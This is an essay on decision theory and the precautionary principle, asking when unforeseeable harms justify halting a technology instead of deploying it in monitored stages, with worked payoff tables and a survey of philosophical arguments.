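# When Unforeseeable Harms Justify Halting a Technology Instead of Deploying It in Monitored Stages

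## The choice between stopping and proceeding in stages

Some technologies may cause serious harm that nobody can foresee before people start using them. A society has roughly three options for such a technology. It can halt the technology by stopping its development or use. It can choose staged deployment, releasing the technology in growing steps, with monitoring and the power to stop or reverse at each step. Or it can release the technology in full and respond to harms as they appear. Scientists and governments faced this choice in the 1970s over recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another). They have since faced it over viruses that laboratories deliberately make more dangerous, "mirror" bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, heritable changes to human genes, and the most capable AI systems.

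Most serious debate is between halting a technology and deploying it in stages, and both sides appeal to caution. Supporters of staging hold that small trials are how people find out whether a technology is dangerous. Supporters of a halt reply that, for some technologies, the first trial could itself be disastrous. Each side is probably right about some technologies, so it is useful to ask which features of a risk make stopping rational.

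### Kinds of halt

A moratorium is a halt meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met, while a ban has no planned end. People often confuse the two, but the scientists and ethicists who called in 2019 for a global moratorium on gene-edited children explicitly ruled out a permanent ban. In their text, reprinted by UNAM Global, an outlet of Mexico's national university, they asked for a fixed period with no clinical use at all, and for each country to commit voluntarily to approving nothing after that unless certain conditions hold.

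International law contains bans, moratoria and some hybrids. In *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering*, Gupta, Biermann and colleagues (2024) surveyed treaties that prohibit or restrict dangerous activities. Their example of the strictest type is the rule against weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, which has no exceptions. The prohibition on mining in Antarctica is looser because states can modify it after 50 years through a new binding agreement with safeguards. It does not expire automatically, so it falls somewhere between a ban and a very long moratorium.

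A funding pause withholds money for research without prohibiting the research itself. In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, until it had adopted a new policy (U.S. Government, 2014). It could only encourage scientists who already had grants or had other funders to stop as well. A non-use agreement is a promise among states not to use a technology, usually with measures to keep it from becoming ready for use. The proposed Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, for instance, would rule out public funding, outdoor experiments, patents, deployment and support in international institutions.

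The scope of a halt may matter more than its name. The germline moratorium is a halt on use. According to The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, it would cover the implantation of edited embryos, but not laboratory research or work on cells that no child inherits. Other halts also cover research or testing. Gupta and colleagues note that the chemical weapons regime prohibits research aimed at making such weapons, and that the nuclear test ban treaty covers every test, including peaceful ones. A halt on use alone has the large advantage of letting people keep learning while they wait, but it does not help when the experiment itself is dangerous, as with a virus that might escape from the laboratory that made it.

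### What staging involves

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), on the release of genetically modified organisms, requires a form of staged deployment that it calls the "step by step" principle. Those who release an organism gradually reduce its containment and increase the scale of release. They take each new step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones, covering human health and the environment, indicates that they can. Before an organism can be sold, it must be field-tested in ecosystems it could affect. Once a product is on the market, it must be monitored under a plan that covers delayed and unforeseen effects as well as expected ones. The first consent to sell it lasts only for a fixed period.

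Staging needs a small first step, a way to detect harm and a way to reverse the step. Reversal is the weakest part of the European scheme. The directive's preamble acknowledges that living organisms may reproduce, cross frontiers and have irreversible effects, but it says only that "means should be sought" to retrieve them in an emergency. This may not matter much where harm scales with exposure, because a small trial can then do only a little harm. But a small first step offers little protection where a single release can cause the full harm.

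### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

"Nobody can forecast the harm" can mean several things, and they call for different responses. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations where people know the possible outcomes and have well-founded probabilities for them, and "uncertainty" for situations where the probabilities can't be measured. In one of Knight's examples of risk, some champagne bottles burst, but a producer loses a nearly constant share of them and can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labour or materials. Fire insurance achieves the same thing by pooling many buildings. Both methods need a group of similar cases from which to work out a probability, and a radically new technology is often too close to unique to have one.

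Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded or agreed probabilities for them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells, is a lake that seems to be dying. The authorities can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. One scientific opinion is that the chemical will save the lake, another that the lake will recover anyway, and a third that it will die whatever anyone does. Everyone accepts that the chemical would do some harm to animals that drink there. All the outcomes are on the table, then, but nobody can say how likely each opinion is to be correct. (The policy research institute RAND uses the term more broadly. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also counts disagreement about how a system works, or about how to value the outcomes.)

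Unawareness means not having thought of some possible outcomes, also called "unknown unknowns". In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who is deciding whether to release a moth against the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth may or may not eat the cactus, but doesn't think of the possibility that it might eat native plants instead and become a pest. Estimating the probabilities of her two outcomes more carefully would not help, because she has left out the dangerous third one. In the real Australian case of the 1920s, the moth did wipe out the cactus, though some other imported pest controls there went badly.

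The distinction between risk and deep uncertainty does not obviously change what people should do. Knight thought it makes no practical difference in a single isolated decision, because a person turns a hunch into rough odds and acts on those as on any others. But he also thought sensible people rarely treat a decision as isolated unless a whole fortune or a life is at stake. An irreversible catastrophe puts that much at stake. A champagne producer can recover from a bad year, and insurers can spread a fire loss over thousands of policies, but a society that loses everything on one technology has no later chance to make up the loss.

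### A payoff table

A simple invented example shows that the choice between stopping and proceeding in stages depends heavily on the decision rule people use and the outcomes they list. Suppose a new technology will either be safe, cause a harm that monitoring catches in time, or cause a harm that people notice too late to undo.

| | Safe | Harm caught in time | Harm seen too late |
|---|---|---|---|
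| Full release | 100 | −200 | −1000 |
| Staged deployment | 80 | −10 | −1000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staging gives up some of the benefit because it is slower, but it reduces the catchable harm from 200 to 10 because the problem appears while the release is still small. It does nothing to reduce the late harm, because the damage is complete by the time anyone notices. Halting scores zero in every case if we assume, in its favor, that the world without the technology is the baseline and that stopping does no damage of its own.

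Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With all three columns, the worst outcomes are −1000 for full release, −1000 for staging and 0 for the halt, so maximin recommends halting. Deleting the last column changes the figures to −200, −10 and 0, and maximin still recommends halting. It would do so even if the worst that staging could do were a loss of 1, whatever the possible gain. The usual complaint against maximin is that it ignores possible gains in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin recommends the first, which improves the worst outcome by 1 but lowers the best by 8. The rule has the advantage of needing very little information, since people only have to rank the outcomes from better to worse.

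Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. An option's shortfall in a given state of the world is the difference between its result and the best result any option could have achieved in that state. The rule doesn't need probabilities either, but it does need a numerical measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

| Regret | Safe | Harm caught in time | Harm seen too late | Largest, without late harm | Largest, with late harm |
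|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 200 | 1000 | 200 | 1000 |
| Staged deployment | 20 | 10 | 1000 | 20 | 1000 |
| Halt | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Staging is the clear choice if the last column is left out, with a largest regret of 20 against 100 for the halt. Including that column makes the halt the better choice by a wide margin. A late harm much smaller than 1000 would still reverse the choice, as long as it exceeded 100, the benefit that the halt gives up.

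The two rules can also disagree about whether to act at all. In the lake example, if the death of the lake is valued at −12 and the side effects of the chemical at −5, the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17, with the lake dead and the animals harmed, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the largest regret from adding it is 5, while the largest regret from doing nothing is 7, in the case where the chemical would have saved the lake. Each rule has defenders who regard it as the proper meaning of precaution, so calling a policy "precautionary" does not show whether it favours acting or doing nothing.

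Expected value uses probabilities. One multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the highest total. Suppose the catchable harm has a 20% chance, and call the chance of the late harm *q*, which leaves 0.8 − *q* for the safe outcome. Then:

- staged deployment: 80 × (0.8 − *q*) − 10 × 0.2 − 1000*q* = 62 − 1080*q*
- full release: 100 × (0.8 − *q*) − 200 × 0.2 − 1000*q* = 40 − 1100*q*
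- halt: 0

Staging is better than full release for any value of *q*, but it is better than halting only if *q* is below 62/1080, or about 5.7%. If the late harm were ten times as bad, at −10,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.6%.

The same arithmetic shows how good the monitoring has to be. Suppose the technology has a 25% chance of doing one sort of harm or the other. With the original payoffs, staging is better than halting if monitoring misses less than about 23% of that harm. With a late harm of −10,000, the limit falls to about 2%. Supporters of staging who rely on expected value therefore need some evidence about how good the monitoring is, and it isn't enough to point out that trials produce knowledge.

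That evidence may not exist under deep uncertainty. One expert may put *q* at 2% and another at 10%, with no track record to choose between them, and the option with the higher expected value then depends on which expert one believes. Unawareness adds to the problem because, as Steele and Stefánsson point out, standard decision theory takes the list of possible states as given. A committee that has not thought of the late harm will draw a table with two columns, find that staging does well on both expected value and minimax regret, and go ahead in good faith. It could add a column for "something we see too late", but it would then have to choose a payoff for a harm that nobody has described. As the figures above show, that payoff could determine whether stopping or staging comes out ahead.

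Without the last column, staging looks very attractive because it risks a loss of 10 for a possible gain of 80. Almost the whole case for stopping in this example depends on harm that monitoring misses.

### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with such choices through the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of proof of danger does not justify failing to protect against serious harm. The weak form, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, from a meeting of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautions when an activity raises threats of harm, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

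In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel describes a dilemma that critics raise against the weak and strong forms of the principle. They argue that the weak form is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. They call the strong form incoherent because precautions can also risk harm, in which case the principle forbids the same step it recommends. Steel thinks the solution depends on proportionality, the idea that a response should match the size of the risk, but he adds that this idea needs more work before it answers the critics.

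Neither form of the precautionary principle does much to settle the choice between halting and staging. The Rio wording allows either, because a halt and a closely monitored trial are both protective measures. The Wingspread wording favours a halt, at least where proponents could prove safety only by running the trial they need permission for.

### Five views

Five arguments go further than the principle does. Worst-case reasoning supports a halt when only a halt rules out catastrophe and certain other conditions hold, the best-known list of which comes from John Rawls. The argument from unawareness is that new technologies have surprised people before, so any list of harms probably understates what a release could do. Defenders of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, point out that governments can usually lift a halt later but cannot always recall a release.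 Supporters of staged deployment doubt that anyone can predict well enough to choose once and for all. They can cite Lempert (2025), who warns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice based on predictions often undermines trust and gets in the way of good decisions. Those who emphasize the harms of stopping reply to all the arguments for a halt that stopping also has victims, including the people the technology would have helped.

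## The worst-case argument for stopping

Anyone who followed maximin in every decision would do very little, because almost any activity could conceivably end in disaster. Philosophers who defend worst-case reasoning therefore limit it to certain situations. The best-known limits are three conditions from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought maximin made sense for them because they cannot reliably estimate probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it secures, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the options it rejects. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) and added that the threats must be realistic. The secured minimum must also be acceptable (Internet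 Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The case for a halt is strong when a technology has no track record, could credibly kill most people, and would enter a society that is already comfortable without it. Because nobody knows the odds, nobody can defend deployment by claiming that they are good. People could lose nearly everything, and at best they would improve lives they already find acceptable.

Gardiner's version also avoids a problem with plain maximin, which favors a halt over staged deployment even when the worst that staging could do is a trivial loss. His conditions require the rejected option to have an unacceptable possible outcome. If monitoring would catch every harm in time, staging has no such outcome, so the argument supports a halt over staging only where a staged release could itself end in catastrophe.

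The condition that people care little about the possible gains is probably the hardest to meet. They may care little about a slightly better sweetener, but patients waiting for a treatment care a great deal about what a new technology might offer them. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This reading doesn't require the gains to be small, but it is a much bolder claim.

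Gardiner thinks his principle matches people's judgments in familiar cases such as buying insurance, although insurance is a slightly odd example because insurers have good statistics. *There Is No Core to Precaution* disputes this, arguing that no single rule or formula can capture the variety of precautions people take in practices like navigation. That may be true of precaution in general, but an argument for halting needs the principle only for a narrow class of catastrophes, where the objection is weaker.

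### Steel's tests

Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle uses a template rather than maximin: if a threat is harmful enough and the evidence for it is good enough, people should take a certain precaution. Decision makers specify the level of harm, the standard of evidence and the precaution for each case. Their choices must pass two tests, which together make up what Steel calls proportionality. Consistency requires that the same version of the principle not also recommend against the precaution. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution among those that pass the consistency test.

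Suppose a company wants to release a new microbe that eats spilled oil, and the safety target is to avoid lasting damage to ocean life. Steel would have regulators look for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. Counting any harm that someone can imagine would give contradictory advice, because someone can imagine both the microbe destroying the plankton and an oil spill that only the microbe could have cleaned up. A stricter standard, such as requiring a known biological mechanism, might rule out only the second danger, and the advice to halt would then be consistent.

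A halt might still fail on efficiency. If a trial in sealed tanks would meet the same safety target at a lower cost, Steel's version favours the trial. A halt is the right precaution only when no less costly option is safe enough.

Steel also gives historical evidence for taking precautions early. He found that delays after early warnings often led to serious and lasting harm. In supposed cases of excessive precaution, governments often didn't regulate at all, or took mild, reversible steps such as requiring a warning label on products with saccharin. This is decent evidence that regulators have erred more often by waiting. But the effects of a warning label are a poor guide to how much we would lose by halting a major technology.

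### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make a worst-case argument that does not depend on any of Rawls's conditions. They start from "ruin", a loss that allows no recovery, such as a gambler losing everything or a species dying out. If each exposure to a risk has an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of survival is 99.9% after one exposure, about 37% after 1,000, and below 1% after 5,000.

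Taleb and colleagues conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They apply this rule only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They include genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and interbreed with wild ones. They exclude small amounts of nuclear power because they consider the harm local and fairly well understood.

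This argument relies on repeated risks, so it is awkward to apply to a decision that a society makes once. A one-in-a-thousand risk is still one in a thousand, even if others could take it 999 more times and bring the total risk to 63%. Taleb and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that anyone who finds one such risk reasonable has the same reason to accept the next. They are right that a society can't judge each gamble as if it were the only one, but this seems to support limiting total risk more than refusing all risk. A society that wants at least a 99% chance of surviving all its gambles can take ten at one in a thousand each, and should presumably choose the ten most valuable.

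Ruin is also certain in the long run only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk started at one in a thousand and better safety measures halved it after each exposure, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 0.2%. A new technology may well be either dangerous every time it is used or not dangerous at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each use carries a 1% risk of ruin, and a 90% chance that the technology is harmless. The chance of survival then never falls below 90%, however often people use it.

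Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which does cover single decisions. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. Destruction that lasts forever is then infinitely bad, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite gain. But a halt also has some tiny probability of ending in ruin, so both options have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation gives the same result for a risk of one in a billion as for a risk of one in two. The paper avoids this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That may be reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on a judgment about evidence, and assuming an infinite loss adds nothing to it. If the loss is vast but finite, the choice depends on how probable ruin is under each option.

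The ruin argument against genetically modified crops has another gap. A harm can spread everywhere without being ruinous, as many weeds have. The argument applies to a technology only if there is some reason to think that what spreads could also be ruinous.

The paper's argument about evidence bears most directly on staging. People usually learn from accidents, but they can't learn from ruin because the proof comes only once the loss has happened. Successful trials also show little when the feared event is rare. After 1,000 safe and independent uses, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a risk of about 0.3% per use, which is far too high if the harm is the end of civilization. Taleb and colleagues favour tinkering where mistakes stay small, since a local failure gives people information they can use, but they object to trials that put the whole system at stake.

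### Tiny chances

The economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin in 1975 with an example about two jobs. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job requires a flight that might crash. Under maximin, that person should take the New York job, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi thought it absurd to base the decision entirely on one very unlikely outcome.

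Under Gardiner's conditions, maximin doesn't apply to the traveller, who has good statistics on plane crashes and cares a lot about the better job. But this reply has the uncomfortable implication that a chance of one in ten million could decide the choice until someone measures it, and then count for almost nothing. Defenders can say that this is right, because an unmeasured chance might turn out to be one in ten. They then need a way to exclude dangers that nobody has measured only because nobody takes them seriously.

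### When stopping could be the disaster

It is always possible that a halt will itself lead to catastrophe. The philosopher Neil Manson raised this objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, which holds that the mere possibility of an activity leading to catastrophe is reason enough to stop it. Critics, most prominently the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, call the strong precautionary principle incoherent on similar grounds.

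We can see how this affects maximin by adding a state to the earlier payoff table. In this state, the world faces an emergency, such as a new disease, that only the technology could have dealt with.

| | Safe | Harm caught in time | Harm seen too late | Technology was needed | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −200 | −1000 | 500 | −1000 | 1000 |
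| Staged deployment | 80 | −10 | −1000 | 500 | −1000 | 1000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 | 1500 |

Every option now has the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret favoured the halt before but now favours going ahead.

One could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which are −200, −10 and 0. This would favor the halt again, but only by 10 points over staging. The result also depends on how people draw the table. If they split the last column into one for a disease and one for a famine, the halt has two outcomes of −1000 and loses the tie-break to staging.

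Replacing maximin with equal odds doesn't help much. The philosopher Greg Bognar has argued that Gardiner's principle is redundant, because when nobody has reason to think one state more likely than another, one can give them all the same probability and maximize expected value. With the original three states, staging scores −310 and the halt 0. With the fourth state added, staging scores −107.5 and the halt −250. Adding one state thus moves the halt from clearly best to clearly worst. Critics of Bognar's approach say that assigning equal odds pretends to knowledge nobody has, and the example gives them some support.

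Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, proposed maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle but accepted, as the first of four limits, that precaution must apply to stopping as well as to proceeding. The two sides still don't always balance. In many cases the evidence for one disaster is much better than the evidence for the other, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites histories of past environmental warnings in which the harms of acting and not acting were far from equal. Steel's consistency test uses this difference by raising the standard of evidence until, if possible, only one of the two disasters meets it.

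Rawls's conditions support a different reply. Maximin is supposed to secure a minimum that people can accept. If a halt could realistically end at −1000, halting does not secure such a minimum, and the argument no longer applies.

 A pure worst-case rule probably can't do better than that. When both disasters are realistic, somebody has to compare how likely they are.

The ruin argument has the same problem. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of ruin every year from other causes, which leaves it a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A technology that carries a one-off 1% risk of ruin but then halves the yearly risk raises that chance to about 60%. Someone who cares only about avoiding ruin should use it. Taleb and colleagues distrust such reasoning because interventions meant to prevent harm often create new dangers, and they would rather remove the cause of a threat than add a technology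 to fight it. This rule of thumb has some merit, but it doesn't help against a threat that people did not cause and cannot remove.

### What counts as a real possibility

Much therefore depends on which disasters are realistic enough to count. Hansson's paper describes this as another limit, because people have to exclude far-fetched scenarios and it is hard to find a principled cutoff.

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, suggests that a threat must first meet a minimum standard of plausibility, whatever its size. A sliding scale then applies, on which a worse catastrophe needs less evidence to justify precautions. This order prevents people from justifying precautions against an implausible threat by imagining a bigger disaster. For example, the health effects that conspiracy theorists attribute to 5G phone networks would be terrible,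 but there seems to be no credible scientific basis for them, so the sliding scale doesn't apply. But if there are good grounds to fear catastrophic harm from reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, even limited evidence should be enough to hold the technology back.

Hopster admits that the boundary may be vague, but replies that there are clear cases on either side. That is true, but arguments about halting a technology tend to be about the cases in between.

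Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, raise two difficulties for any such threshold. One is that if the evidence required depends on how severe the harm would be, somebody has to decide whose view of severity counts. An environmental agency may think the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species is grave, while a construction company may not. Taking the most alarmed person's view would require too little evidence in almost every case, and averaging everyone's views would obscure the differences that the threshold is meant to track. The problem is real in cases like the salmon, but less serious for harms that could kill a large share of humanity, which nearly everyone would rate as severe.

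The other difficulty is how to account for confidence in the estimate. Suppose experts put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that their assessment is right. Carter and Peterson observe that multiplying the two figures gives one in 100 billion, so greater doubt about the experts would make the substance look safer. Setting separate thresholds for the risk and for confidence in it also has odd results, since a much smaller risk could fail the test if confidence in it fell just short of the threshold.

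But the multiplication covers only the 1% chance that the assessment is right and ignores the 99% chance that it is wrong. If the risk would be one in 10,000 when the assessment is wrong, the overall risk is also close to one in 10,000, and doubt about the experts makes the substance look more dangerous, as it should. This calculation requires an estimate of the risk if the assessment is wrong. With a new technology, it may be impossible to provide one, so the puzzle remains in the cases best suited to worst-case reasoning.

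In practice, a demand that harms be realistic probably has to mean that each harm needs a known mechanism or a close precedent. That would exclude the wildest fears on both sides, but it would also exclude any danger whose mechanism nobody has discovered yet, which is a serious weakness in an argument about unforeseeable harm.

### Whether precaution can allow trade-offs

Hansson's remaining two limits concern values and framing. Precaution is possible only if people can tell which outcome is worst. That is easy when the choice is between extinction and a recession, but much harder when one option risks the loss of a rainforest and the other a famine. Aldred's reading of Gardiner helps only in the first sort of case, where one outcome is plainly far worse than the others.

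The framing problem is that cautious decisions can add up to an incautious policy. Suppose a regulator reviews twenty new pesticides one at a time and rejects each because it might harm bees. Farmers keep spraying the old pesticides, which are worse. The natural reply is to apply maximin to whole policies rather than single decisions. This is good advice, but it makes maximin less simple, because the regulator now has to work out what people will do instead.

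Both limits raise the question of how far a precautionary rule can let people weigh catastrophe against other things. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that such a rule cannot do this coherently. He stated versions of the precautionary principle as formal rules and proved that each conflicts with conditions for rational choice that most people would accept.

The first conflict is easy to show with numbers. Suppose a rule tells people to prefer the option with the smaller chance of a fatal outcome and to treat two options alike if those chances are equal. Now compare two options that each have a 10% chance of a fatal outcome:

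- Option A has a 9% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of killing a billion people.
- Option B has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 9% chance of killing a billion people.

The rule treats A and B alike. But surely B is better, because it differs from A only in that the worse outcome is less likely and the less bad one more likely. A defender of precaution can easily avoid this contradiction by dropping the instruction to treat equal chances alike and instead considering how bad the fatal outcomes are.

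Peterson's second result is harder to avoid. It uses a weaker rule: if one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to a catastrophe than another, people should reject it, provided the catastrophes are equally bad and neither chance is negligible. Suppose that a halt and a staged release have the same possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

| | Catastrophe | Cure for most cancers | Neither |
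|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Staged release | 2% | 90% | 8% |

If a difference of one percentage point is enough, the rule forbids the staged release however good the cure is, because the rule takes no account of benefits. Peterson's other condition is that likelihood and desirability both matter to some extent, so a large enough improvement in the other outcomes can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe. Anyone who thinks the cure makes the staged release acceptable has to give up the rule.

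Many supporters of precaution replied that Peterson had assumed too much. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that the proof requires people to compare fatal and nonfatal outcomes on one scale, which some of them deny is possible. Steel objected that any figure for how much extra benefit would exactly offset a given extra chance of catastrophe would be arbitrary.

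Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains without these assumptions. He asks only which options people find acceptable in a given choice, so they don't have to be able to rank them all. They also don't always have to be able to say which of two events is more likely. He allows a set of probability estimates, and counts one event as more likely than another only if it is more likely on every estimate. The benefit doesn't have to offset the danger exactly, either. The argument needs only one pair of options in which the more dangerous one is acceptable despite a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe. The precautionary rule directly contradicts this because it rules out any such pair.

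The short proof shows, in effect, that a rule that never allows a trade-off conflicts with the belief that one trade-off is allowed. That may seem a small result, but it means supporters of precaution can't avoid the conflict by appealing to deep uncertainty or to values that resist comparison. They have to say either that no benefit could ever justify a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe, or that their rule has exceptions.

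The philosopher Paul Bartha and co-authors accept the first alternative. They propose that people first minimize the chance of catastrophe and only then consider expected value. This rule is consistent, and it avoids the problem with infinite losses because it still distinguishes a large chance of ruin from a small one. But it also implies that a tiny reduction in the chance of catastrophe outranks any benefit, including a cure for most cancers.

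Stewart discusses a rule that reverses the order. People first keep every option that has the highest expected value on at least one credible estimate. Among those, they choose the one with the highest expected value on its least favourable estimate. In the earlier example, one expert puts the chance of late harm at 2% and another at 10%. Staging has an expected value of about 40 on the first estimate and −46 on the second, while the halt scores 0 on both. Full release is not the best option on either estimate, so the first step leaves only staging and the halt. The second step selects the halt, because 0 is better than −46.

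If the two experts had said 2% and 5%, staging would have been the better choice on both estimates, and the rule would have eliminated the halt. The rule therefore favours a halt when the highest credible estimate exceeds 5.7%, the point at which staging stops being worthwhile. This is much more usable than plain maximin, because it gives benefits some weight and doesn't justify a halt merely because a disaster is conceivable. But it gives a great deal of power to the most pessimistic credible expert, and people will argue about who is credible.

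### Unknown odds and bad odds

Stewart's rule favours the halt because the odds are unclear. Worst-case reasoning can also rest on risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble even when the exact odds are known. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. For example, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins.

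The philosopher Lara Buchak develops the second idea in detail in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), which compares an industrious policy with a precautionary one from the standpoint of future people. The industrious policy has a 5% chance of drastic warming, which she values at −10,000, and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. The precautionary policy cuts the chance of drastic warming to 1%, but its good outcome is worth 0. Ordinary expected value favours the industrious policy, which scores −25 against −100 for the precautionary one.

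Buchak's method starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvements that better outcomes bring. Ordinary expected value multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting at least that much, while a risk-avoidant person multiplies it by a smaller number. One of her examples raises the probability to the power of 2.5, which gives the worst 5% of outcomes about 12% of the weight. The industrious policy then scores about −764 and the precautionary policy about −248, so the precautionary policy ranks higher.

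The same weighting strongly affects the choice between a halt and staging. In the original payoff table, with a 20% chance of the catchable harm, staging was worth more than a halt if the chance of late harm was below about 5.7%. With these risk-avoidant weights, the limit falls to about 1.6%. A halt could then be rational at a known 3% chance of late harm, even without deep uncertainty.

This also works better than the ruin argument for decisions that a society makes only once. As Buchak points out, attitudes to risk matter a great deal in a single choice where some outcomes are far worse than others, but little when people repeat a modest gamble many times, because the results average out. So there is a respectable worst-case argument about one-off decisions that doesn't depend on imagining them repeated.

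Buchak argues that individuals may reasonably differ in how much risk they accept, but that someone who chooses for strangers should not take a risk that a reasonable person among them could reject as too great. A driver whose seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Nobody can ask future people how much risk they would accept, so governments should assume that those people are as cautious as is reasonable. Buchak thinks maximin goes beyond that limit because it ignores good outcomes completely. Her theory allows trade-offs and, she argues, satisfies Peterson's conditions.

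The seat belt example is less convincing when delay is dangerous. A driver taking someone to hospital might be wrong to stop for repairs, and the passengers could reasonably complain about the delay too. Buchak's principle is most convincing when the people who bear the risk of a technology have little to gain from it.

Decision theorists disagree about both attitudes. Risk-weighted theory allows extra weight for worse outcomes, which standard expected utility theory does not. Most people violate the standard theory in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles, but Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that this may be irrelevant to how they ought to choose. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, doubts that avoiding ambiguity is a rational aim and suggests that people should look for robust choices instead.

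Buchak's later paper, *Philosophical Foundations for Worst-Case Arguments* (2023), argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, partly because it identifies the ethical facts that the principle's supporters care about. This seems right for the most serious harms, since someone who opposes a technology because it might kill millions would hardly be reassured to learn that the chance is exactly 3%.

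The reason for a halt affects how long it should last. If the objection is that the odds are unknown, a moratorium can end once research has narrowed the estimates enough. If the objection is that the technology is a bad gamble, better estimates may confirm that. The halt should then continue until someone makes the technology safer or the people at risk have more to gain from it.

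## The argument from harms nobody has thought of

If a harm counts only when someone can point to a mechanism or a precedent, a technology whose dangers nobody has discovered will look safe. Many people reject this standard and think that unawareness (not having thought of some of the possible outcomes) is itself a reason to hold back a new technology, at least when people understand the alternative well. But it isn't obvious how a harm nobody can describe could affect a decision, or why unawareness should count against the new technology rather than in its favor.

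### A column with no payoff

Maximin, minimax regret and expected value all need a list of possible states. The economist Mark Machina suggested in 2003 that people who expect the unexpected can at best add a final state called "none of the above", with very vague consequences. Dominitz and Manski (2026) take up this suggestion in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*.

Suppose the committee that overlooked the late harm follows this advice when choosing between staged deployment and a halt. It writes *x* and *y* for the payoffs it can't fill in.

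| | Safe | Harm caught in time | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged deployment | 80 | −10 | *x* |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | *y* |

Maximin compares the worst outcome of each option, so the committee needs to know how low *x* and *y* could go. If nobody can put a lower bound on either, neither option has a worst outcome to compare.

The other two rules, minimax regret and expected value, depend on *x* and *y* only through the difference between them. Halting's largest regret is 80, in the safe state, so minimax regret favors halting only if it would be more than 80 better than staging in the unknown state. Expected value also needs probabilities. If the unknown state has a 5% chance and the catchable harm a 20% chance, staging is ahead by 58 in expected value across the known states, and halting would have to be more than 1,160 better in the unknown state to overcome that lead. The committee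 therefore has to make some judgment about the size of the missing harm, though it doesn't have to describe it.

### What past surprises can show

A person can have good reason to think there is a hazard she is unaware of, even though she can't name it. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, model a person who sees only part of her situation and becomes aware of more over time. She can see that she missed things in the past, and she knows of no occasion when she had thought of everything. This gives her inductive grounds to believe that she is missing something now, just as past sunrises support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow.

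On its own, this reasoning would apply equally to every option. But Grant and Quiggin add that experience can also teach her that she understands some options well enough not to be missing anything important. They call such an option "secure". If surprises are mostly bad and come mostly from the other options, counting only known risks will make those other options look better than they are. Grant and Quiggin see the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb that corrects for this bias.

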